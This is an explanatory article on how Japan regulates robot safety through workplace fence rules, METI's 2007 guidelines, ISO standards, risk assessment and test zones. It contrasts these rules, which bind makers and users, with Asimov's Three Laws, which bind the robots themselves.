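# Robot laws and ethics codes in Japan, South Korea and China, and the limits of Asimov-style rules

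## Asimov's Three Laws and how robots are regulated in practice

The Three Laws of Robotics are fictional rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov gave to the robots in his stories from the early 1940s on. Since about 2004, government bodies in Japan and South Korea, and more recently in China, have written safety guidelines, an ethics charter, statutes and technical standards for robots that work among people. Most of these documents bind the people who make, sell or use robots, whereas Asimov's laws bind the robots themselves. Commentators have often obscured this difference by treating the documents as real versions of Asimov's laws. A 2007 editorial, *Pandora's box*, traced a revival of interest in the laws to South Korea's plan for ethical guidelines on robots.

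### The Three Laws and the Zeroth Law

Asimov credited the laws to his editor, John W. Campbell, and to a conversation the two had in December 1940. Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's earliest robot stories. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941. All three appeared together in March 1942, in Asimov's *Runaround* (1942). In order of priority:

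1. First Law: a robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it let one come to harm "through inaction".
2. Second Law: a robot must obey human orders unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. Third Law: a robot must protect itself, but only where doing so conflicts with neither of the other two laws.

Asimov later added a Zeroth Law, which takes precedence over the other three. It forbids a robot to "injure humanity" or, "through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". He hinted at it in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), a story about machines that manage the world economy, and stated it in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, the consultant Roger Clarke (1993) reviews all four laws as if they were an engineering design. He cites an objection from one of the novel's characters that a robot can see an injury to a person, but nobody can point to humanity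 or observe an injury to it. A robot under the Zeroth Law has to estimate probabilities for vague groups, and may harm an individual based on that estimate.

### The ranking at work in "Runaround"

In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, are on Mercury to see whether a mining station can reopen. The photocell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and they need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back, and Donovan's radio plot shows that it has circled the pool four times in two hours.

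On a strict reading of the laws, this should not happen. An order outranks self-protection, so Speedy should walk into danger to fetch the selenium. But in the story, each law acts in the robot's brain as a "potential" whose strength varies with circumstances. The Second Law's potential is weak because Donovan gave his order casually, with no hint that lives might depend on it. The manufacturer strengthened the Third Law in this model because the robot is very expensive. Carbon monoxide is seeping from the ground near the pool, and in that heat it attacks iron, so the danger grows as the robot gets closer.

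The strength of the order is the same everywhere, but self-protection grows stronger as the robot nears the pool. Far from the pool, the order is stronger and the robot advances. When it gets close, self-protection is stronger and it retreats. At the distance where the two are equal, the robot does neither, so it wanders in a circle around the pool.

The same equation explains why the engineers' first remedy fails. They have jars of oxalic acid thrown near Speedy, because the acid gives off carbon monoxide when heated. D rises and the robot moves off, but when the gas disperses, D falls and the robot returns to its old ring. Powell then walks out into sunlight that will kill him within about half an hour and calls for help. The First Law's potential overwhelms the other two, and Speedy carries him to the shade. Donovan then sends the robot to a different pool with orders to get the selenium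 no matter what, which makes S large, and it returns in 42 minutes.

Clarke treats the deadlock as an example of the Buridan's ass problem, in which a donkey starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. He proposes programming the robot to recognise a deadlock and break it with an arbitrary choice. This would have freed Speedy, but the robot would still have weighed obedience against self-preservation, whereas the laws rank obedience higher. Anyone who built such a robot would have to make its mechanism follow that ranking, and the laws do not specify how.

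### Four kinds of rule

People use "robot laws" for at least four instruments, which differ in whom they bind and what happens when someone ignores them.

| Instrument | Who must follow it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics charter: a published code of conduct | Whoever the charter names, usually makers and users | Normally no penalty, at most public criticism |
| Statute, including the regulations under it | The people and firms it names, such as employers or manufacturers | Penalties or orders from the authorities |
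| Technical standard: an agreed specification | Nobody, unless a law or a contract requires it | Nothing in itself, though a firm may lose a customer or an easy way to show that it meets the law |
| Rule programmed into the machine | The machine | A malfunction, for which only people can answer |

A Japanese workplace rule shows how a statute typically deals with robots. Article 150-4 of the Ministry of Labour's *Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health* (1972) covers industrial robots in operation. Employers must put up a fence or enclosure, or take other necessary measures, wherever contact with the robot might endanger workers, according to a leaflet from the successor ministry, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. The rule applies to robots with a rated output above 80 watts. It places no duty on the robot or its maker.

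Makers in Japan have a softer obligation. Anyone who designs, manufactures or imports machinery must by law *endeavour* to prevent accidents with it, and Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare based its general guideline on machine safety on that duty. The European Union is stricter with manufacturers. Its machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for the design and construction of machines and has an article on penalties. How strict a statute is therefore depends on how it words the duty and who has to meet it.

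Standards have no legal force of their own, but they gain it when a law relies on them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes most international robot standards, refers to the "voluntary nature of standards" in its robotics vocabulary, ISO (2021). Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare tells employers who want people and robots to work together without a fence that they can either do their own risk assessment or follow ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. In the EU, the machinery regulation devotes an article to the "presumption of conformity", according to EUROGIP's *Machinery from the Directive to the new Regulation* (2023). Under this principle, a product that meets a recognised standard counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then prove the machine's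 safety another way.

A citizen can break a country's laws and take the consequences, but Clarke quotes the writer Neil Frude's observation that Asimov's robots cannot break theirs, because their makers have built the laws into the circuitry. If such a robot injures someone, a court could not treat the injury as disobedience. Either somebody programmed the robot badly or tampered with it, or the rule did not fit the situation. Clarke therefore wants a way to audit each robot for faulty or altered programming. Asimov's stories also include a safeguard beyond the laws. The manufacturer only leases its robots, so that it can withdraw old models after 25 years at the latest.

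### Industrial robots, service robots and the fence

ISO defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator (usually an arm) with at least three programmable axes, used for automation in an industrial environment. A service robot performs "useful tasks for humans or equipment" in personal or professional use, such as cleaning, carrying things, guiding visitors or giving physical support. ISO puts medical robots in a separate class. The distinction between industrial and service robots depends more on use than on build. Mobility alone does not put a robot in either of these two categories (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

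Factories have traditionally protected workers from robots in two ways. Shimizu, Saito and colleagues, writing for Japan's occupational safety institute, call these the principle of isolation and the principle of stopping. Isolation means a fence around the danger zone, and stopping means an interlock, a sensor or door switch at the entrance that lets the machine run only while nobody is inside. South Korea's workplace rules, in the version that Hyundai Robotics' *Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards* reproduces, also call for fences or similar devices during automatic operation. Under the same rules, a worker servicing a robot should lock its start switch and keep the key, or hang a warning sign on the switch.

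Much of the appeal of fences and interlocks is that the robot needs no information about people. But both require a boundary between people and the moving machine, and a delivery robot on a pavement has none. A care robot that helps a patient out of bed has to touch the patient, so a fence that kept them apart, or an interlock that stopped the machine whenever a person came near, would prevent it from doing its job.

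"Runaround" contains a crude interlock. The station's older robots cannot walk unless a human rider sits on their shoulders, a feature their makers added to reassure a nervous public. When Powell is in danger, one of them walks towards him without a rider and ignores his order to stay away, because the First Law overrides everything else. A safety engineer would see this as a serious defect, because a factory interlock is meant to cut the power whatever the robot's program is doing.

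The standards also treat industrial and service robots separately. The current rules for installing industrial robots, ISO (2025), exclude service robots and consumer products, and do not cover hazards that arise when the public has access. ISO 13482 covers service robots. A new edition, now in final draft, includes conditions for physical contact between robots and people.

Even stopping a robot that balances on legs can be dangerous, because a two-legged machine may fall on someone if it loses power. The engineering association IEEE found in a report on standards for humanoid robots that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stands stably without active control (IEEE, 2025). ISO has begun to fill this gap with a committee draft on self-balancing mobile robots, but the draft covers only industrial settings.

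### Risk assessment and a worked example

Where a robot cannot be fenced off, engineers use risk assessment instead. They first define the machine's limits: what it is for, where it will work and for how long. They then list its hazards, meaning anything about it that could injure someone, from assembly to scrapping. For each hazard, they estimate how severe and how likely an injury could be, and decide whether the combination is acceptable. If it is not, they change something and assess again. The general standard for this procedure is ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010).

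Designers should first try to remove a hazard or reduce it, for instance by using less driving energy. They should then add protective devices such as guards and sensors. Warnings and instructions to the user come last, for the risk that remains. According to IDEC, a maker of safety switches, design comes first because it is the only step that can eliminate a hazard altogether. Guards can fail, and people overlook warnings. The EU machinery regulation, as reproduced by Certifico, requires manufacturers to apply these principles "in the order given".

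Consider a 50 kg delivery robot that could run into someone in a corridor. The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

At 1 metre per second, the 50 kg robot has ½ × 50 × 1² = 25 joules of kinetic energy. Halving the speed reduces this to ½ × 50 × 0.5² = 6.25 joules, a quarter as much. Halving the mass would only halve the energy, so it is better to cut speed. Halving the speed also cuts the braking distance to a quarter, from 50 cm to 12.5 cm if the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second. The speed limit makes a collision less likely and less severe. The designers could then add a bumper that cuts the motor on contact, and then a warning light.

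Neither energy figure settles whether a person gets hurt, because that also depends on where the robot hits and whether the point of contact is a padded panel or a metal corner. A slow robot can also injure someone by pinning them against a wall while its motor keeps pushing. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2013) took this into account when it clarified the fence rule in December 2013, in a notice that covers force as well as kinetic energy. As one example of a robot that poses no danger in this respect, the notice describes a machine whose construction, and not just its control software, keeps both below harmful values. By that test, a motor and gearbox that cannot exceed half a metre per second count for more than software that slows a faster motor. To prevent trapping, the notice suggests a gap of at least 500 mm between the arm and nearby structures, or a mechanism that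 a person can push open by hand without power.

The delivery robot has no concept of harm and does not need one, because its speed limiter only has to compare one measured number with another. To follow the First Law, the robot would have to recognise a human being, predict how its movements will affect that person, and decide whether the outcome counts as "harm", a word with clear central cases but no fixed boundary (legal theorists call this open texture). However, the limiter covers only half of what the First Law demands. It reduces the injuries that the robot itself might cause but does nothing for a patient who slips in the corridor. A robot forbidden to allow harm "through inaction" would have to hurry over and help, and a limit of half a metre per second would delay it.

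## Japan's safety guidelines for next-generation robots, 2004–2007

In 2007 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued safety guidelines for next-generation robots, a term that covered service robots and factory robots that work beside people. Japan already had binding rules for robots that operate behind fences, which it had adopted after a fatal accident. The new guidelines followed three years of policy papers in which METI and its advisers tried to work out how to keep people safe around robots without a fence.

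### Kenji Urada's death and the rules of 1983

In July 1981 Kenji Urada, a worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant, was servicing the equipment around a faulty robot when the robot's arm pressed into his back. He died of ruptured internal organs. Japan had no rules specific to robots at the time, according to Kazuyuki Fujimori of the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association, who traced the history of the rules in a study funded by the health ministry. In a nationwide survey a year after the accident, the Ministry of Labour counted six accidents with industrial robots in 1981, five of them from contact with a robot's arm.

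Urada's death was the first caused by a robot in Japan, as the association noted in its 2018 manual on robot systems. Writers on robot law sometimes describe it as the first anywhere, but a robot's arm had struck and killed an American, Robert Williams, in January 1979 while he was working at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan.

The Ministry of Labour added four articles on industrial robots to its safety ordinance in June 1983. One is the fence rule, Article 150-4. The others deal mostly with work inside the fence, where many of the accidents happened. Fujimori describes a common pattern in which a robot or a machine connected to it malfunctions, a worker steps in to fix the problem, and the robot suddenly starts moving again. Article 150-5 therefore requires employers to stop the robot before anyone cleans, oils, inspects, repairs or adjusts it. If the robot has to keep running,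 for instance while a worker teaches it a movement, employers must write working rules, provide a way to stop it at once and put up a sign that work is in progress. They must also give special training to the people who do this work.

All these duties fall on employers. Japan's safety law requires makers of especially dangerous machines, such as certain boilers and cranes, to get a permit before building them, but it doesn't require one for robots. In September 1983 the ministry published a technical guideline with advice on choosing, installing and using robots. The ministry also exempted robots with weak motors from the rules, and it exempted arms that only repeat one simple movement because workers can easily foresee what such an arm will do. A robot that finds its own way through a hospital is much less predictable, and most of the people around it have had no training.

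The association credits the rules and the later standards with reducing accidents, but in 2018 it still reported about 30 industrial robot accidents a year. In more than half of them, a robot crushed, caught or struck someone.

### From the Fukuoka declaration to the Robot Policy Committee

In February 2004, participants in an international robot fair issued the Fukuoka World Robot Declaration. They predicted that next-generation robots would live with people as partners, support them physically and psychologically, and help create a safe and peaceful society. They also called for test zones and standards, but the declaration imposed no duties on anyone.

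That spring, METI issued a vision report on how people and robots might live together in 2025. In May 2004 it named robots as one of seven priority industries and forecast that Japan's robot market would grow from about ¥0.5 trillion to ¥6.2 trillion by 2025, with more than half of that in robots for daily life. Sales of non-industrial robots were then only about ¥7 billion a year. METI's advisers hoped the public would accept robots more readily once makers had dealt with safety, so the safety guidelines were part of industrial policy from the start.

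These advisers formed the Robot Policy Committee, which began work in January 2005 under Hirofumi Miura, president of Kogakuin University. Its members included executives from Fanuc, Yaskawa and Toyota. The committee published an interim report in 2005 and its final report in May 2006. It defined a robot as an intelligent machine with sensors, a control system and a drive. This definition covers some cars and household appliances, but not software without a body.

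The 2005 World Exposition in Aichi served as a trial. Visitors could see robots that cleaned, stood guard, received guests or looked after children, and a self-driving wheelchair. A special panel reviewed the makers' safety specifications to judge whether the design reduced the danger enough and whether staff at the site could realistically watch for any remaining danger. The makers also had to take out insurance. No robot caused an accident during the six months of the exposition.

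This record is weaker evidence than it sounds because staff supervised the robots and the makers could screen users in ways that a hospital or household cannot. The wheelchair's makers turned away people whose clothing might catch in it, who understood neither Japanese nor English, or who could not press the emergency stop.

### Responsibility before and after an accident

The committee assumed that people accept some risk from a robot because they find it useful. In an English summary of the committee's work, Takahashi (2007), the director of METI's industrial machinery division, wrote that it is nonsense to discuss the safety of useless robots that nobody uses. He also acknowledged that no product is free of risk.

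The committee divided a maker's responsibility into duties before and after an accident. Beforehand, the maker must take the safety measures that a conscientious maker would take from the user's point of view, in line with the state of the art. If those measures could not prevent an accident, the maker must compensate the victim, for instance through insurance. The committee thought that a maker who had taken those measures should not face unlimited claims.

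For the duties before an accident, the committee relied on ordinary risk assessment for machinery and collected examples from makers. The maker of one cleaning robot for the Expo listed 60 hazards and judged that 38 had to be reduced before they were acceptable. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries considered about 100 hazards for Wakamaru, a household robot that receives visitors. The company gave the robot soft hands, kept its internal voltage to 30 volts or less, and fitted mechanical stops that left a gap of at least 12 mm inside the elbow to avoid trapping fingers. Before selling the robot, the company used a checklist to find out if the buyer's rooms had downward steps or open flames.

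In a footnote, the committee warned makers against treating hazard sensors and software as parts that ensure safety, because in its view they only make a collision less likely. It added that in Europe, a maker who wanted to rely on these parts for safety had to show that they were dependable enough under standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electronic systems.

Insurers had seen too few cases to estimate how often robots would injure people, or how badly, so each decided for itself whether to cover compensation for accidents and at what price. The committee wanted a neutral body to collect reports of accidents and near misses, and it thought makers would need some incentive to submit them.

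Japan's Product Liability Act already applied to robots. Masahiro Kobayashi, a lawyer on the committee's safety working group, explained what it might mean for them. The maker of a household robot should foresee that water will splash on it, dust will settle on its sensors and children will climb on it. If the robot cannot detect a flight of stairs, it has a design defect, and the maker is not excused even if the manual forbids using it upstairs. Following an ISO standard is no defense either, once the victim has proved a defect. Sellers and leasing firms generally fall outside the Act, though victims may still be able to sue them under the Civil Code. A careless user may receive less compensation.

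Kobayashi's reading conflicts with the committee's hope of protecting makers who had taken the recommended steps beforehand. A court applying the Act would ask whether the robot was as safe as people could expect, so a maker could lose the case even after following every step.

### Sorting robots by contact and autonomy

The committee decided against detailed standards for each type of robot because the technology was changing too quickly. It suggested instead sorting robots by whether the users are trained specialists, whether the robot shares a space with people (and if so, whether it is always touching them), and whether the user can change how it moves. METI used a similar approach in slides from September 2010, which grade the main types of service robot on three scales.

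| Type of robot | Contact with people | Autonomy | How varied and unknown the people are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication robots, such as desktop humanoids | Low | Medium | Low |
| Mobile robots under human control, for disaster work or inspection | Low | Low | Low |
| Mobile robots that act mostly on their own, for cleaning, guarding or delivery | Medium | High | Medium |
| Robots worn on or held against the body, such as robot suits | High | Low | Low |
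| Robots that people ride | High | Low | High |
| General-purpose humanoids | Medium | High | High |

No type scores high on both contact with people and autonomy, and the robots that touch people most have little freedom to make decisions. Much of the danger of a robot suit comes from the force that a motor can put on a joint, which the maker can limit by design. Asimov's robots most resemble the general-purpose humanoid, which is highly autonomous and deals with people the maker cannot know in advance.

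### The announcement of 2006 and the draft of 2007

In May 2006, METI officials told reporters that the planned guidelines would require makers to install enough sensors to minimise the risk of a robot running into people, according to The Japan Times. Makers would also have to use soft, light materials, so that a collision would do no harm, and fit emergency stop buttons. The officials planned to finish the guidelines by the end of the year. They were also considering an independent body to test robots, and legal arrangements for insurance.

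The newspaper's list began with sensors, which the committee had told makers not to rely on. The committee gave priority to measures like soft, light materials, because these still work when the robot fails to detect someone. A reader of the news report could easily have concluded that sensors would keep people safe.

METI missed its deadline, and in early 2007 Takahashi was still describing the guidelines as future work. By April there was a draft, titled in English "Draft Guidelines to Secure the Safe Performance of Next Generation Robots". The news agency UPI, drawing on a story in The Times of London, quoted from it in *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007). The drafters defined risk by "the occurrence rate of danger" and "the actual level of danger", which are the likelihood and severity used in ordinary risk assessment. So a robot that often brushes against people's sleeves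 may pose less risk than one that rarely falls on a child. The drafters intended people to make this estimate when they assess a robot.

The draft also called for a panel of industrialists, academics, officials and lawyers to devise stricter measures. Every advanced robot was to carry a system that logged the injuries it caused. A year earlier, the committee had mentioned aircraft flight recorders as a possible model. The robots' logs could have given insurers some of the accident data they lacked.

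METI issued the final version later in 2007 as 次世代ロボット安全性確保ガイドライン ("Guidelines for Ensuring the Safety of Next-Generation Robots"), which sets out basic principles for all such robots. Although officials had spoken in 2006 of requirements for makers, the guidelines carried no penalties. Makers were still subject to the Product Liability Act and could not count on compliance with the guidelines as a defence. Later Japanese guidance on robot safety has referred to them. Japanese bodies still publish guidance of this kind, most recently the AI Safety Institute's guide to evaluating the safety of AI robotics (2026).

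### Seven robots under examination

*Consideration on safety for emerging technology* (Kabe, Tanaka and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Safety Engineering Laboratory, a non-profit organisation in Tokyo, applied these principles when it examined seven service robots for their makers. Most of the robots were still in development. Takashi Kabe, who headed the laboratory, and his co-author Noboru Sugimoto had both served on the Robot Policy Committee's safety working group, which Sugimoto had chaired. The study therefore shows how people close to the policy put it into practice, but it is not an independent test of it.

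The makers first assessed the risks and reduced them through design. The laboratory then judged whether the remaining risk was tolerable, using a principle from British safety practice, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The principle sorts risks into four bands:

- **Intolerable:** the maker should abandon the design.
- **Upper ALARP:** the risk is undesirable, and tolerable only if reducing it further is impracticable or would cost far more than the improvement is worth.
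- **Lower ALARP:** the risk is tolerable if reducing it further would cost more than the improvement is worth.
- **Broadly acceptable:** the maker need do nothing more.

To compare costs with benefits, the laboratory used a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 negligence case. A maker is not negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B > P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury it would prevent, and L is the loss from that injury. Suppose that a better control system would prevent an injury that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring over a robot's lifetime and would cost ¥20 million. P × L is then ¥20,000. If the system adds ¥50,000 to the price of each robot, the maker may leave it out. If mass production brings the cost down to ¥10,000, the maker may not.

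When a serious and identifiable hazard remained in either of the two ALARP bands, the laboratory called it a critical hazard. It then used a test from American product liability law to ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the danger. If no such design was available, the maker had to describe the hazard in the operating manual.

| Group | Robots and known weights | Critical hazards |
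|---|---|---|
| Communication robots in public spaces | Fujitsu's Enon (50 kg); ALSOK's guard and guide Reborg-Q (90 kg) | A child jumps onto the robot and falls with it; the robot falls down stairs and hits someone |
| Cleaning and transport robots in buildings | Fuji Heavy Industries' cleaner Robohiter (135 kg); medical transport robots from Matsushita (120 kg) and Tsumura | The robot drives over the limb of a person lying on the floor; it tips over; someone pours water on it; a user modifies it |
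| Termite robots for spaces under floors and above ceilings | Machines from Asante (4.4 kg) and Daiwa House | None apart from unreasonable misuse |

Some makers tested the communication robots with a child-sized crash dummy and measured the result with the head injury criterion, which car-safety engineers calculate from how sharply and for how long a head accelerates. When a moving robot ran into the dummy, the value was below 10, which the laboratory considered acceptable. In the worst case, where a robot toppled over with a child hugging it, the value rose to 1400. Kabe and colleagues cite medical studies in which life-threatening head injuries become probable above 500. The car industry's limit is 700 or 1000, depending on how the impact is timed.

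The greatest danger these robots posed to a child came from the robot falling over, and more collision sensors would have done little to prevent that. The laboratory placed the risk in the upper ALARP band and recommended that the maker tell users where the robot should not go, such as near stairs. This advice addresses falls down a staircase but does not protect a child who pulls a robot over on a level floor.

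The laboratory was also lenient about electronics. None of the robots had control software that met IEC 61508, because compliance would have made up most of the production cost while the robots were still in development. The only sensor with safety-grade reliability was the bumper on the cleaning and transport robots, which triggered an emergency stop on contact. For other hazards, the laboratory restricted where and how people used the robots. Kabe and colleagues acknowledged that such restrictions make a robot less useful, but expected cheaper safety electronics to solve the problem once makers moved to mass production.

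The makers identified the critical hazards that the laboratory checked, so the examiners could also have missed any danger that a maker overlooked. The laboratory also intended its reports to help makers defend themselves in court after an accident. Neither point invalidates the measurements, but both are reasons to treat the list of hazards as incomplete.

Two years after METI published its guidelines, Kabe and colleagues wrote that there were no worldwide safety standards or regulations specific to service robots. They called for international test methods, third-party certification, more trained examiners and suitable insurance. They thought it was too early for a general guideline because the robots differed so much in size, shape and function. Their references do not include METI's guidelines.

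### The comparison with Asimov's First Law

Bill Christensen, who runs a website on science-fiction technology, interpreted the 2006 announcement differently. In *Asimov's First Law*, he wrote that the planned guidelines would be "a first attempt at a formal version" of that law, or at least of the part that forbids a robot to harm people. This qualification was sensible, because METI also wanted to keep robots from injuring people, but nothing in its plans would have made a robot rescue anyone.

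Even on harm, the First Law is absolute, while METI's advisers accepted that some risk would remain and weighed it against the robot's usefulness. Under METI's guidelines, the maker rather than the robot also judges what could cause harm, and then changes the machine, for example by widening a gap or padding a hand. The proposed log would have given the robot a slightly larger role, since it required some way to detect an injury, but it would have recorded the harm only afterwards.

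The clearest difference between METI's guidelines and Asimov's laws is the emergency stop button, which would let a person decide whether to stop the machine. In "Runaround", Powell orders a robot to stay away, but it disobeys because he is in danger.

Kobayashi's legal notes for the committee come closest to describing a robot that judges for itself. He expected robots to become too complicated for ordinary people to remember all the instructions, and suggested that engineers and lawyers discuss robots that refuse mistaken commands. Such robots would put safety above obedience, as Asimov's do, but Kobayashi raised the idea as one possible way to prevent accidents that a maker could not excuse by filling the manual with warnings.

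## Japan's robot test zones, safety standards and street rules

METI's 2007 guidelines gave makers principles for designing safe robots, but traffic law governed whether robots could use pavements, and labour law governed whether factory robots could work without fences. From 2003 on, Japanese authorities permitted such uses one at a time. Each permission covered a particular type of robot in a particular setting and set conditions that makers, employers or operators had to meet.

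### Special zones for tests in public

In 2003 businesses, universities and local government in Fukuoka Prefecture founded a council to develop a robot industry. The prefecture and its two largest cities, Fukuoka and Kitakyushu, then applied to become a special deregulation zone, or *tokku*, an area where the national government relaxes certain rules. The government approved the application that November.

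The main obstacle to testing robots on public streets was the Road Traffic Act, which made no provision for power-driven machines other than cars and motorcycles, according to *Fukuoka's robot zone breeding ground for innovation*. Police had also cracked down on several public robot displays over the years, as Engadget's *Robot's public defender* (2004) recounts. Inside Fukuoka's robot zone, researchers could collect data on busy roads and on street corners with steps. In the zone's first project, a robot went shopping in a busy district of Fukuoka. Waseda University also tested two walking machines there, the humanoid WABIAN-2R and WL-16RII, a pair of legs that can carry a seated person. These were known as the world's first tests of two-legged robots on public roads.

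Osaka, Gifu, Kanagawa and Tsukuba later set up their own zones. In *Towards Integrated Governance for Intelligent Robots*, the legal scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng (2017) calls such a zone a "shock buffer" because regulators and makers can discover unexpected risks there before a robot goes on sale. Whether they do depends on how closely the test resembles ordinary use. If engineers walk beside the robot, ready to catch it, the test reveals little about what would happen without them.

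The zones gave researchers a lawful way to test, but the general traffic rules stayed the same until 2022, when Parliament changed them for small delivery robots. In a notice on the amendment, Ishikawa Prefectural Police (2023) explained that the change was made because trials around the country had shown that these robots could use the road as pedestrians do if operators took certain safety measures. The authorities also relied on trials when they decided to let people ride small motorised devices on the pavement and to treat the riders as pedestrians. The notice refers to trials in many places, so neither change can be credited to Fukuoka's zone alone.

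### Working beside industrial robots from 2013

In factories, the obstacle was a 1983 rule that required fences around robots. For many years, factories could leave only weak robots unfenced, under an exemption in the rule. The exemption became less useful when later safety rules called for risk assessment. In a 2017 manual for firms that build robots into production lines, the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association noted that an employer might then have to fence off a weak robot too.

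Factories in Europe and America began using robots without fences around 2000. In 2006 ISO added "collaborative operation" to ISO 10218, meaning that a robot designed for the purpose works directly with a person in a defined, shared space, where the two may touch. For example, a worker might hold a guiding device on the robot's arm, lead the arm to a part and have it grip the part. Once the worker has moved the arm back across a boundary, the arm continues automatically.

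Japan's labour ministry asked its research institute whether to allow collaborative operation of industrial robots. *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* (Saito, Hoshi and colleagues, 2015) describes a survey that the institute's researchers carried out in 2011 among 36 robot makers and 14 users. Forty-two percent of respondents wanted the ministry to permit collaborative operation, most often so that workers could feed in parts or change tools while the robot was running. On this basis, the ministry decided to permit it.

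ISO's approach relies on employers and makers to identify hazards themselves, but the survey also found that 44% of the makers and 36% of the users did not collect information on accidents or near misses. Over a third of each group had no design criteria for guards and did not know that standards for them existed. The percentages are rough because there were only 50 respondents, but they gave the ministry good reason to doubt that companies would assess risks thoroughly just because a standard called for it.

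Saito and colleagues therefore recommended that the ministry make risk assessment compulsory and require a written record of it. They took the idea from the European Union, where a maker must keep a technical file that inspectors can examine if they suspect a machine is unsafe. The ministry adopted much of this on 24 December 2013. It left the text of the fence rule alone and changed its official interpretation of when contact with a robot endangers workers. The new interpretation contains two sets of conditions:

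- **For the employer:** assess the risks, reduce them until contact with the robot no longer endangers workers, and keep a record of the result.
- **For designers, makers and installers:** follow both parts of ISO 10218, which cover the robot and the complete system around it, and draw up a technical file and a declaration of conformity. The employer must then use the robot within its intended conditions.

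The ministry's leaflet for employers presents these as alternatives. The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association interprets the change more strictly and treats the employer's risk assessment as a precondition for relying on ISO 10218. It also warns in its manual that the whole installation has to be safe, not only the robot. A robot designed for collaboration is still dangerous if it holds a blade. The ministry's notice refers to the 2011 editions of ISO 10218, which ISO replaced in 2025.

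The ministry's notice on force and kinetic energy, issued the same day, referred to limits that ISO was still preparing. ISO published them in 2016 as a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The association concluded that Japan was the only country to have made this specification mandatory. That conclusion seems too strong, because the notice mentions the limits only in an example of a safe robot.

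### What replaces the fence

The association's manual compares three ways for a robot to hand a part to a worker. The simplest uses the usual fence with an interlocked gate. In the second, the fence has an opening with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through. The worker can reach in while the control system restricts the robot's position, speed and force. The third has no fence, so sensors must constantly measure the distance between the person and the moving parts, and the control system must slow or stop the robot in time.

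The more a robot moves near people, the more their safety depends on electronics, so it matters how a sensor fails. A traditional interlock lets the machine run only while it receives both a command to run and a signal confirming that the area is clear. If the sensor breaks, the confirmation disappears and the machine stops. A sensor that signals only when it detects danger is less safe, because if it breaks, it sends nothing and the robot keeps moving.

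In 2006, METI's advisers warned makers not to rely on hazard sensors for safety. Functional safety standards have since made such sensors easier to justify. Under these standards, engineers estimate how often a part will fail dangerously, and a sensor that constantly checks itself for faults may score well enough. The association still advises designers to rely on control systems as little as possible, because proving them dependable takes a lot of work and money.

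Saito and colleagues built a demonstration robot to show employers how two of these protections work. One device checks that a stopped joint stays still. If the joint moves, it pushes a switch out of its middle position, which cuts the power. In tests, the device detected unintended movement within 0.4 mm. The researchers thought this was precise enough to prevent harm from an accidental start, but said only a risk assessment of the actual workplace could confirm it.

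### Standards for makers and operators of service robots

The 2013 change covered only industrial robots. In 2009 Japan's New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public research funder, began a project to bring service robots into practical use. In the Tsukuba zone, the project set up a safety testing centre that offers certification for personal care robots.

ISO published its standard for these robots, ISO 13482, in 2014, and that edition is still current. It covers robots that fetch and carry things (mobile servant robots), robots that support or strengthen a person's movements (physical assistant robots), and robots that carry people. Japan adopted the standard as JIS B 8445 and has added narrower standards for particular designs. Certification can reassure buyers and help clarify who is liable, according to Weng, but a certified maker may still lose a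 product liability case.

ISO 13482 covers robot design, which cannot remove every risk. For example, Kabe and colleagues advise keeping guide robots away from stairs, but this can work only if the shopping centre or hospital running the robot follows the advice. Japan wrote a separate standard for such operators, JIS Y 1001. The current edition is the Japanese Standards Association's *Requirements for safety management system of robot service using service robots* (2019).

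An operator that follows JIS Y 1001 sets up a safety management system. It assesses the risks itself, because the way people use a robot creates hazards the maker may not have foreseen. It then sets safety objectives, makes sure staff are competent, and prepares for emergencies. The standard also calls for internal audits and regular management reviews. Operators have to consider passers-by and other third parties as well as the people the robot serves.

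For the guide robot, the shopping centre might choose a route that avoids the stairs, train an employee to watch for children climbing on the robot, and plan what to do if it falls. It would also report problems to the maker, since JIS Y 1001 calls for operators and makers to exchange information. METI's committee had wanted accident reports to go to a neutral body, where insurers and competing makers could also have learned from them, but an operator can meet the standard by informing only the maker of its own robot.

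The standard is voluntary and, according to its text, "not intended to increase or change legal requirements". In 2023, ISO published ISO 31101, an international standard on the same subject.

### The New Robot Strategy of 2015

By the time ISO 13482 appeared, the government wanted to remove legal obstacles across many industries. In 2015 it adopted the New Robot Strategy, a five-year plan to make Japan's robot industry more competitive. The government's Robot Revolution Realization Council examined which laws were obstacles. Weng lists the Road Traffic Act, the Industrial Safety and Health Act and the laws on radio, aviation, medical devices, road vehicles, computer access and consumer products, along with two items on standards.

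The list shows why the council did not propose a single robot law. A drone needs airspace, a care robot may count as a medical device, and a machine that receives commands or sends video by radio needs suitable frequencies. A different authority handles each. The council planned to ease existing rules where they blocked useful robots and create new ones where consumers needed protection. It also gave field tests an important role.

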